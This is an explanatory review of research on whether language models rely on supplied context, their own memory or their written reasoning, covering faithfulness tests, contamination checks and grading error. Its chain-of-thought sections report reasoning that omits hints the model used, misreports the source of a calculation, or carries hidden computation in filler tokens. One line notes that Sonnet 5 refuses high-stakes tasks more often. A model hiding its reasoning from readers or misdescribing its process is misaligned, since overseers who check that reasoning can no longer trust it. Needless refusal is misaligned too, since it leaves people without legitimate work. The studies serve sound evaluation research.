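### Newer models

Results from November 2026 suggest that current models still accept plausible false passages. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 MMLU-Pro questions about psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably answer unaided. A model then wrote documents arguing for the most believable wrong option, without being told which option was correct.

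Overall, the five models usually gave the document's answer. They also did so on an older set of conflicting passages, but not on the *FaithEval* items, whose claims are easier to recognise as false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew, and these responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in their answers to the user.

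Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues. On tasks that required GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge, plausible conflicting text lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

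### Invented subjects

A false passage can make a model hesitate, so a low score may reflect the conflict and not poor reading. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, avoided this by asking about subjects that don't exist. They wrote three versions of 50 simple statements:

- *Supported*: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
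- *Contradicting*: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- *Imaginary*: The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

A model knows nothing about the Zogloxians, so it has to read the statement to say what they fought for. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all answered almost perfectly. When the statement contradicted what the models knew, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. Most of the errors were refusals to answer, and few were answers from memory. If a test counted only correct answers, these refusals would look like failures to read the statement.

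The researchers then changed the imaginary statements so that they no longer answered the question. The Zogloxians *did not* fight for women's rights, or *might have* fought for them, or *would have* if their society had been progressive. The right response was to say that the text gave no answer. All the models except Mixtral handled plain negation fairly well, but every model did much worse with "might have" and "if". In nearly 95% of the ChatGPT errors the researchers examined, the model had answered as though the qualifying words weren't there. These models are old and the sets are small, but the errors can't have come from memory, because the statements were imaginary.

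In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to newer models and longer texts. They replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping totals and the order of events consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of questions correctly with the real texts and 92.3% with the altered ones. All nine models scored lower on the altered texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

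When a model failed a reasoning question about an invented text, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory, because the questions no longer named anything it would recognise. Familiar names may have made the real texts easier to follow, just as they may have made code easier for agents to follow before researchers renamed its parts.

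Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half were replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A half-changed text contains false statements about things the model knows, while a fully invented one doesn't, so the dip suggests that conflict with the model's knowledge causes errors beyond those caused by unfamiliarity.

### When rejecting the passage is right

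A model that answers "Germany" after reading that the United States declared war on Taiwan has given the correct answer. *ClashEval* would mark it right, but *FaithEval* would mark it wrong. A high score for following false passages could therefore mean that a model uses its context carefully or that it accepts false claims too easily.

Whether a model should rely on the context or its own knowledge depends on the task. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, give the example of a newspaper opinion article. A model asked to summarise the argument should follow the article, but one asked to criticise it needs outside knowledge. To learn which source a model used, researchers can record which answer it gave, without scoring either answer as correct. They can also state in the prompt which source to follow, though the result then partly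 measures how well the model follows the instruction.

Making a model more truthful can make it worse at following a context that contradicts what it knows. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested methods that aim to improve truthfulness by adjusting a model's internal states or word probabilities. One of them, TruthX, raised a small Llama 2 model's score on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%. But the model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 26.7% on questions that required it to accept false facts from the prompt, such as that Stan Lee created a wrestling programme. All the methods they tested lowered accuracy on these questions.

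### How often passages contradict a model

Most retrieved passages presumably don't contradict what a model knows, and Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more errors than ordinary use would. Their figures show how often a model adopts a passage's claim when that claim conflicts with what the model knows. If 2% of passages falsely contradicted something GPT-4o knew, and it adopted 60.8% of those claims, false passages would cause errors in about 1.2% of answers. The 2% is hypothetical, because none of these experiments measured the real rate.

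The rarity of such contradictions matters less when the aim is to find out how a model uses its context. An edited passage separates the context from the model's own knowledge, which normally agree, and it can do this without being typical. But the edit must not change how the model normally works, which is harder to establish.

### When the passage and memory agree

A model may detect that a passage is false and treat it differently from a true one. Basmov and colleagues found signs of this when they added "might have" or "if" to their supported and contradicting statements. Models were more likely to give an answer that the text didn't justify when the text agreed with what they had learned in training. When the text contradicted what they had learned, most models declined to answer more often, which happened to be correct. Testing only the contradicting statements would have overstated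 how well the models read.

Another approach leaves the passage true and examines the model's internals. *From RAGs to rich parameters* did this with Llama-2 and Phi-2, using 1,209 facts such as the location of the Space Needle. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short context that mentioned the answer once. The researchers used causal tracing, described earlier, and *attention knockout*, which stops the position where the model predicts its answer from taking information directly from a chosen earlier word.

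Blocking the subject of the question, such as "Space Needle", lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 5%. Blocking the answer word in the context lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. The models therefore relied more on the context than on the subject, which normally triggers recall of the fact.

The researchers conclude that the models relied mainly on the context and made very little use of memory. But the answer kept at least three quarters of its probability even when the model couldn't draw directly on the answer word. Some of that may have come from memory, or from other words that had already absorbed the answer. The causal tracing is also hard to interpret, because the researchers corrupted the whole context as well as the subject when a context was present, but only the subject when it wasn't. Restoring one component might recover less because more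 of the input was corrupted. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) extended the tracing from 50 facts to more than 1,200 and also found a weaker role for memory, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Minder and colleagues looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from the context or from its own knowledge. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and instructed it either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. They trained the model to follow both instructions, then copied internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying activity from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, although the answer appeared only in later layers.

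They then found a single direction, *u*, in the model's internal state, *h*, after layer 16 that controlled the choice. They removed whatever the state contained along that direction and put in a chosen amount, *c*:

new *h* = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

Here *u* has length 1, and *u* · *h* is the amount of *h* that lies along *u*. Setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. Without instructions about which source to use, the trained model answered 83% of questions correctly under both settings, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary model, which lacked the extra training. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral.

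Minder and colleagues found and tested the direction *u* only on conflicting statements, and it worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the context. In principle, the value of *u* · *h* could also reveal which source a model is using when both hold the same answer, but its meaning may change when there is no conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, small components that move information between words. When the degree of conflict changed slightly, some heads that had seemed to favour the context switched to favouring memory, and others did the reverse.

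## Written reasoning the answer did not need

Many models also supply their own context by writing out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The answer then appears to depend on this reasoning, but reading it can't confirm that, since models can also write confident accounts of images they were never given. Researchers therefore remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. This tests whether the model used the reasoning, not whether the reasoning supports the answer. It also shares a problem with the tests in earlier sections, because the model may not have needed the text to answer.

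### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard tests. An Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters reasoned through multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, usually in three to six sentences. The researchers then changed the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
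- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots, to see whether the model benefited merely from having more room to compute.
- They paraphrased it, to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what share of the population has at least four, and it correctly worked out 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. This change in its answer shows that the model was using its reasoning.

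The dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly lowered it. The effects of cuts and mistakes varied widely between datasets. The scores in the last two columns below are averages over the places where the researchers intervened. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes |
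|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC (easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short often changed the answer. Some of these changes must have replaced right answers with wrong ones, or one wrong answer with another.

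Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare models of different sizes: how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight datasets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. These models are now several years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the tests.

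### Why easy questions make reasoning look unfaithful

Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if a model settles on its answer before writing anything, there is no strong reason to expect its reasoning to be faithful. They acknowledged that it could still be faithful. A model may be able to answer an easy question directly and still accurately describe how it reached the answer. They couldn't check whether the reasoning was faithful because they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

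High accuracy also forces the same-answer rate up. If each question has one correct option, a model that is right both times must give the same answer both times, so

same-answer rate ≥ accuracy without reasoning + accuracy with reasoning − 1

On the easy ARC questions, accuracy was 96% in both runs, so at least 92% of the answers had to match, regardless of how the model used its reasoning. On AQuA, the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, so the formula gives no minimum.

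The mix of questions can therefore change the measured rate for the same model. Suppose a model always answers one set of questions correctly, with or without reasoning. On a second set it is always wrong without reasoning. Reasoning corrects 90% of those answers, and on the other 10% the model repeats its wrong answer. Here are two tests of 100 questions drawn from these sets:

| | Mostly easy test | Mostly hard test |
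|---|---|---|
| Questions solvable without reasoning | 80 | 20 |
| Questions not solvable without reasoning | 20 | 80 |
| Same answer, solvable questions | 80 | 20 |
| Same answer, other questions | 2 | 8 |
| Measured "unfaithfulness" | 82% | 28% |

Suppose a larger model can answer half of the 80 hard questions without reasoning and otherwise behaves the same way. Its rate on the mostly hard test is 20 + 40 + 4, or 64%. It looks more than twice as unfaithful as the smaller model, although the only difference is that it can solve more questions without reasoning.

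Reporting only the hard questions doesn't fix this measure. The 10% rate on those questions is just the share of wrong answers that reasoning did not correct. If the researchers also required a correct final answer, the rate would be zero by definition. Measuring faithfulness on hard questions requires a test that alters the reasoning or examines its content.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the distinction between support and use to written reasoning, under the names *sufficiency* and *necessity*.

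### The link with accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with three families of open models. Llama 2's same-answer rate generally rose with size, as Lanham and colleagues had found for larger models. On the easy ARC questions, it closely followed accuracy:

| Llama 2 on ARC (easy) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Same answer with and without (%) |
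|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| 13 billion | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| 70 billion | 91.8 | 91.9 |

Very weak models could also score high. Pythia 70M, with only 70 million parameters, gave the same answer on every one of these questions but got just 22.8% right. It had a strong preference for one letter, much like the Llama model that chose A on the Ukrainian judges' exam. Across all the models and datasets, the same-answer rate was almost unrelated to accuracy, with an R² of 0.025. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.)

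To correct for letter preference, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then calculated

normalised rate = same-answer rate / same-letter rate after shuffling

After this correction, R² with accuracy rose to 0.740. But the formula itself creates part of that link, because it gives a higher rate to models that know more answers. A model that always chooses A has a same-answer rate of 1 and a same-letter rate of 1, so its normalised rate is 1. A model that knows every answer to a four-option test also has a same-answer rate of 1, but it follows the correct option to its new position and repeats the letter only about a quarter of the time, so its normalised rate is about 4. Since the normalised rate is a ratio that can exceed 1, it can't be read as the share of answers that are unfaithful.

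A second version of the test avoids the normalisation. The researchers put the options in a different order in each run and checked whether the model chose the same option, whatever its letter. On the harder ARC questions, Pythia 70M's rate of choosing the same option fell from 99.6% to 23.0%. Across all the models, the R² between this rate and accuracy was 0.862. So the link with accuracy doesn't depend on the normalisation, though a model that answers correctly in both runs will still always choose the same option.

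Bentham and colleagues therefore caution against using the same-answer rate to measure faithfulness, and reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning. Their result also doesn't show that accurate models reason faithfully. Larger models may rely less on their written reasoning, but the same-answer rate can't distinguish this from their greater ability to answer without it.

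When people judge the reasoning, by contrast, unfaithfulness is associated with wrong answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, where 0.5 is chance, and matched or beat every automatic measure designed for the task. Those measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but none did detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language-model judge did better on both, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The human labels aren't a direct record of the model's process, though, and a wrong answer may have made readers more suspicious of the reasoning.

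*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) defines faithfulness differently, counting an answer as less faithful if it depends on reasoning steps that don't support it. By this measure, models tended to be more uncertain about their less faithful answers. The definition therefore partly determines whether faithfulness seems to rise or fall with ability.

### Mistakes in easy and hard problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how a model's reliance on its reasoning varies with difficulty. They kept only questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly with reasoning, then inserted a mistake into that reasoning and made the model continue.

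| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Mistake led to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The mistakes in GSM8K were changes to numbers or operations, while those in the other datasets were false statements or bad arguments. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the kind of mistake, Jia and Mu swapped the kinds. False statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. They attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty. But false statements had led to wrong answers at most 24.2% of the time on the same arithmetic problems, so the kind of mistake mattered a great deal there.

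A model that still answers correctly may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to distinguish these cases, but the share it classed as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the judging model. The cases are also harder to distinguish in models trained to check their work. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, fewer mistakes reached the answer. The model therefore seems to rely less on its reasoning by this test, but it may only be checking that reasoning more carefully.

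*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removes one sentence of reasoning at a time to test whether each step is necessary. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on this test and answered 92% of the questions correctly, so a model can be accurate and still depend on many of its written steps. A low necessity score would be harder to interpret, because the remaining sentences may repeat what the removed one contained.

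### How much models solve without writing

Newer models can solve many math problems without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. It solved 45.2%, compared with 90.6% when it could reason first. These scores imply that it solved at least 45% of the problems only when it could reason, and at least 36% both with and without reasoning. When answering immediately, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes.

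Memory can also make reasoning unnecessary. On better-known competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without reasoning, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination and assembled the new set to avoid it. If researchers cut short the model's reasoning on the older problems, it could still answer from memory.

Greenblatt's results also update the 2023 finding about dots. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, Opus 4.5's score without reasoning rose from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text helped about as much. But on generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%.

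*Reading Between the Dots* found that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 perform calculations while processing filler. Copying the models' internal activity at the filler from one problem to another swapped the answers. Long filler therefore isn't a neutral replacement for written reasoning, because a model may use it to work out the problem again without writing anything down.

Researchers still use a version of the filler test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the reasoning with a single ellipsis, which leaves much less room for hidden computation. It scores faithfulness as 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so a model that can answer without the reasoning still scores 0.

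### Clues that the model must work out

Another way to measure faithfulness is to give a model a hint about the answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The post notes that the models didn't need written reasoning for the task. A hint may name the correct option, which a model can copy without working anything out.

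In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research group METR tested cases where the model does need to reason about the clue. It chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and required whole-number answers, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To test whether a clue required written reasoning, METR asked the model to solve 100 variations of it without writing any reasoning. If the model succeeded at most 1% of the time, METR counted written reasoning as necessary. By the same test, the three simple clues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier evaluation did not require written reasoning.

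METR collected 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with clues that required reasoning. The model plausibly left out both the clue and the main steps of working it out in only three of them. Under a stricter definition, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. For example, if a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23, which shows the calculation but misreports its source.

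The result is partly expected, since a model that can't work out a clue without writing out its reasoning has to write at least some of it. That reasoning could have been unreadable, but it almost never was. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* also found less faithful reasoning on harder questions. This seems to contradict METR's result, but the two tests varied the difficulty of different things. A graduate-level science question may be very hard to solve while the hint beside it takes no reasoning to copy. METR made the clue itself harder, so the model needed the reasoning that METR checked.

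## Sorting correct answers by cause

How often models answer correctly without their context varies widely between tests. The table below lists the main results described so far and two others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) ran RACE, a four-option reading test, with and without its passages. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) averaged results from five tests that combine images with web browsing. GPT-5.1's scores without images come from counts by Asadi and colleagues.

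| Test | Material removed | Model and year of study | With it (%) | Without it (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Passage | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | 96.3 | 67.4 | 25 |
| MGAL (UN reports) | Document | Average of 12 models, 2026 | 73 | 31 | 25 |
| NovelQA, four options | Novel | GPT-4, 2024 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 25 |
| NovelQA, own words | Novel | GPT-4, 2024 | 46.9 | 34.3 | Near 0 |
| RepLiQA, share of the key's words | Invented article | GPT-4o, 2024 | 60.9 | 8.6 | Not known |
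| Well-known people and places | Retrieved passages | Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | 77.6 | 83.7 | Near 0 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Images | GPT-5.1, 2026 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| MicroVQA | Images | GPT-5.1, 2026 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 20 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Images and videos | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 53.6 | 6.6 | Low |
| BrowseComp, best of four attempts | Search tools | MiniMax M2.5, 2026 | 73.0 | 44.5 | Near 0 |
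| EvoBrowseComp, English | Search tools | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 46.2 | 9.0 | Near 0 |
| Five image-and-browsing tests | Browsing tools | Gemini-3.1 Pro, 2026 | 63.2 | 38.6 | Near 0 |
| Competition mathematics | Written reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 90.6 | 45.2 | Near 0 |

Averaging the scores without context would not show how often models generally answer correctly without it, because these tests are not a random sample of the questions people ask. Researchers chose some tests because they suspected that models didn't need the context, and built others, like the fresh questions of Wang and colleagues, so that models would need it. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, went further and dropped every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the case files. It then reported how those same models scored without the files on the remaining questions. As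 the paper acknowledges, this selection biases the scores downwards.

The scores also measure different things. Models got four attempts at each BrowseComp question, RepLiQA scores count matching words, and multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. Some prompts required an answer, while others included the option to decline. Even on a single test, the rate depends on the model. Without the RACE passages, Gemma 4 26B got 48.2% right, about 19 percentage points less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

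### Five causes

Several researchers have listed ways a model can be right without its context. Joren and colleagues described eight types of correct answer, and Balepur and colleagues found five strategies in reasoning traces. Brown and colleagues distinguish shortcuts based on knowledge from those based on patterns in a test's answers. In their example of a knowledge shortcut, a model can answer a question about a refrigerator's height using the typical height of refrigerators. These lists overlap, and five causes cover nearly everything in them.

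| Cause | Examples | Tests that help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A yes-or-no question; an ambiguous question that the model happens to read the right way | Ask repeatedly, with shuffled options |
| Cue in the wording or options | One option differs from the rest; the same answer is usually right | Ask without the options; give the options alone |
| Inference from general knowledge | The model rules out false options or supplies a missing link | Reword the question; read the reasoning |
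| Memorisation of the source or test item | The model recalls a published fix or a leaked answer | Rename entities; compare dates; search training data |
| Error by the grader or in the key | A grader accepts a wrong answer | Human review |

A model that recalls the capital of Wyoming could have learned it from any of thousands of texts. In this scheme, such a fact counts as general knowledge, while memorisation means recall of a particular source or test item. The distinction is useful in practice because a new question about the same fact removes any benefit from having seen the old question, but not from knowing the fact.

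### Repeating the question

A model that guesses among four options has a 1 in 4 chance of being right once, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right eight times in a row on the same question. Researchers should shuffle the options each time, because otherwise a model that always picks A would seem to know some of the answers. Yes-or-no questions are harder to check, because a model guessing at random would get about four out of 1,000 right all eight times. A model that tends to answer "yes" would do much better on questions where "yes" is correct, so researchers should also ask the opposite question.

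For written answers, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts into four categories by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S answered questions about them correctly. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

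| Category | Likeliest answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24 |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23 |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17 |
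| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36 |

The categories predicted later performance well. After further training on highly known facts alone, the model correctly answered 98.7% of new questions in the top category, 60.1% in the second, 9.0% in the third and 0.6% in the last.

The weakly known category probably includes some lucky guesses. Journalism is a common occupation, so a model with no information about Scott McGrew might still answer "journalist" at least once in 160 samples. Prompting the model for an invented person's occupation would show how often it gives that answer by guessing.

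*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used the same categories with 20 prompts and classed 46.6% of facts as highly known. It included only types of facts for which that share was above 30%, so the higher figure doesn't show that its model could recall more facts in general.

### Separating cues from knowledge

Asking the model to write an answer without seeing the options removes any cue they contain. If the model then fails, it may have relied on such a cue before, or it may have recognised an answer it couldn't produce. Giving it the options without the question helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that still answers correctly must be using a cue in the options.

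*MedQA-MM* (2026) makes a similar comparison by training two models to answer medical image questions without the image. One gets only the options, and the other gets the question and the options. If only the second can answer a question correctly, the question's text helped. The helpful part could be a careless phrase or a proper description of the patient's symptoms, so someone still has to read the question to tell which.

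Brown and colleagues' text-only model can separate patterns in a test from knowledge the model already had. For each multiple-choice question, they record the probability that the model gives the correct option before training and after training on other questions from the test:

Δs = probability after training − probability before training

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.80, the model learned a pattern from the other questions that helps with this one. If it was 0.80 all along, the model didn't need the other questions. A simpler classifier, trained on features such as the average size of each type of object, makes the patterns easier to identify. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the classifier relied almost entirely on that average, which is a good guide for objects such as dishwashers that barely vary in size.

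Some coding questions contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 fixes that a GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench. In 32.67% of those cases, the issue included the complete solution. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes an issue that suggests using `raise ValueError`, exactly as the official fix does. Reviewers can find such cases by comparing the issue with the fix.

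Rewording a question should make little difference to a model that infers the answer from general knowledge. A changed answer suggests that the model relied on a particular phrase or recognised the original item. An unchanged answer is less informative, because a model may also recognise a reworded item. This may have happened when Chen and colleagues reworded SWE-bench issues.

If the model writes out its reasoning, a reviewer can check whether the steps lead to the answer without any memory of the source.

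### Looking for memorised items

Renaming people, places or files makes it harder for a model to use its memory of a text. If the context is also removed, many questions become impossible to answer from knowledge, such as one about the capital of an invented state. A model that still picks the correct option must be using a cue or guessing. If the context is kept, renaming tests how well the model can read when it can't rely on familiar names.

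Researchers can also compare questions from before and after a model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* warns that its 90-day window is approximate, because some facts may have leaked early and models have different training cutoffs. Newer questions may also differ in difficulty.

When the training data is public, researchers can search it directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of web text searchable and looked for questions from 24 benchmarks. They divided each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at each word, and calculated

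η = pieces found in the web text / all pieces

They called a question clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious if it fell in between. For reading tests, they searched for the passage instead of the question. When they searched DCLM-baseline, a collection made for training language models, they classed 40.1% of SQuAD passages, 32.6% of the harder ARC questions and 27.7% of MMLU questions as dirty. They found no dirty questions in HellaSwag or Humanity's Last Exam.

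A language model then sorted the dirty entries by what the matching pages contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had the question and the correct answer in the same form as the benchmark, while 10.9% had the question but no answer. About 1% were false matches, which happened with very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

A match shows only that a model trained on that text could have memorised the question. It shows even less for SQuAD, because the passages come from Wikipedia and can appear online without the questions. Finding no match doesn't rule out memorisation, because the search requires identical text, including capital letters, and so misses paraphrases and translations. Results also vary between collections. The share of SQuAD passages classed as dirty was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in the next.

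*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to its training data. When the training data is private, researchers can ask the model to reproduce a benchmark item. Chen and colleagues graded such recall of SWE-bench issues on a four-level scale, from no recall to recall of the actual code or tests.

### Checking the grader and the key

None of these tests explains an answer that was marked correct but is wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three coding systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. Reviewers should also read answers marked wrong, because strict graders reject some correct ones.

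The choice of grader can affect measured accuracy as much as the context does. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), different judges ranked systems almost identically, but the average accuracy scores they gave differed by up to 12.1 points. That is more than GPT-4 gained on NovelQA's multiple-choice questions from having the novel. Using the same grader for answers produced with and without the context reduces this problem, although the grader may treat the two kinds of answer differently.

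An error in the answer key can also reveal memorisation. If a model gives the key's wrong answer without seeing the context, sound knowledge can't explain the match. The model may have guessed, followed a cue, made the same common mistake as the person who wrote the key, or memorised the item.

### A record for each question

The results of these tests are most useful when researchers keep them together for each question. One question from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights the state. The options are Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use it in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* as an example of a question that doesn't need its image. The results below are hypothetical.

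| What to record | Entry for the Wyoming question |
|---|---|
| Question, options, key and publication date | As published; the key is Cheyenne |
| Model version, settings and full prompts | The same wording with and without the map |
| Human review | The key is correct; the map shows the state but doesn't name its capital |
| Ten attempts with the map, options shuffled | Right 10 times |
| Ten attempts without the map, options shuffled | Right 10 times |
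| Ten attempts without the map or options | Writes "Cheyenne" 10 times |
| Ten attempts with only the options | Right 3 times |
| Reworded question, without the map | "Cheyenne" |
| Question changed to ask about Louisiana | "Baton Rouge" |
| Search of public training data | The exact question appears on a quiz page |

Ten lucky guesses in a row would happen about once in a million tries, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Given only the options, the model did about as well as guessing, and it could name the city without them. It also changed its answer when the question was about Louisiana, so it wasn't just picking the same option every time. General knowledge is therefore enough to explain the answer. The model may also have memorised the question from the quiz page, and none of these tests rules that out.

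The record should include the answers as well as their marks, and it should count refusals separately from wrong answers. *RECON*'s filter did not count them separately.

### Estimating which inputs a question needs

Running every test on every question takes a lot of work. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced SRCoD, a method that estimates which inputs are enough to answer each question in a benchmark. They tested 14 models in four conditions: with the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The models saw the answer options in every condition.

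SRCoD fits a statistical model to these answers. For each combination of model and question, it estimates

P(correct) = σ(base + *v* × image + *t* × text + *vt* × joint)

Here *v* is 1 if the image is present and 0 otherwise, and *t* is defined the same way for the question. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Each of the four terms depends on the model's ability with that kind of input and on how hard the question is.

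For a model of average ability, this gives four probabilities of a correct answer: p₀ with neither input, p_v with the image, p_t with the question, and p_vt with both. SRCoD compares them as follows.

| Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | min(p_v, p_t) − p₀ | 0.45 |
| The image is enough | p_v − max(p_t, p₀) | −0.20 |
| The question is enough | p_t − max(p_v, p₀) | 0.20 |
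| Both are necessary | p_vt − max(p_v, p_t) | 0.05 |

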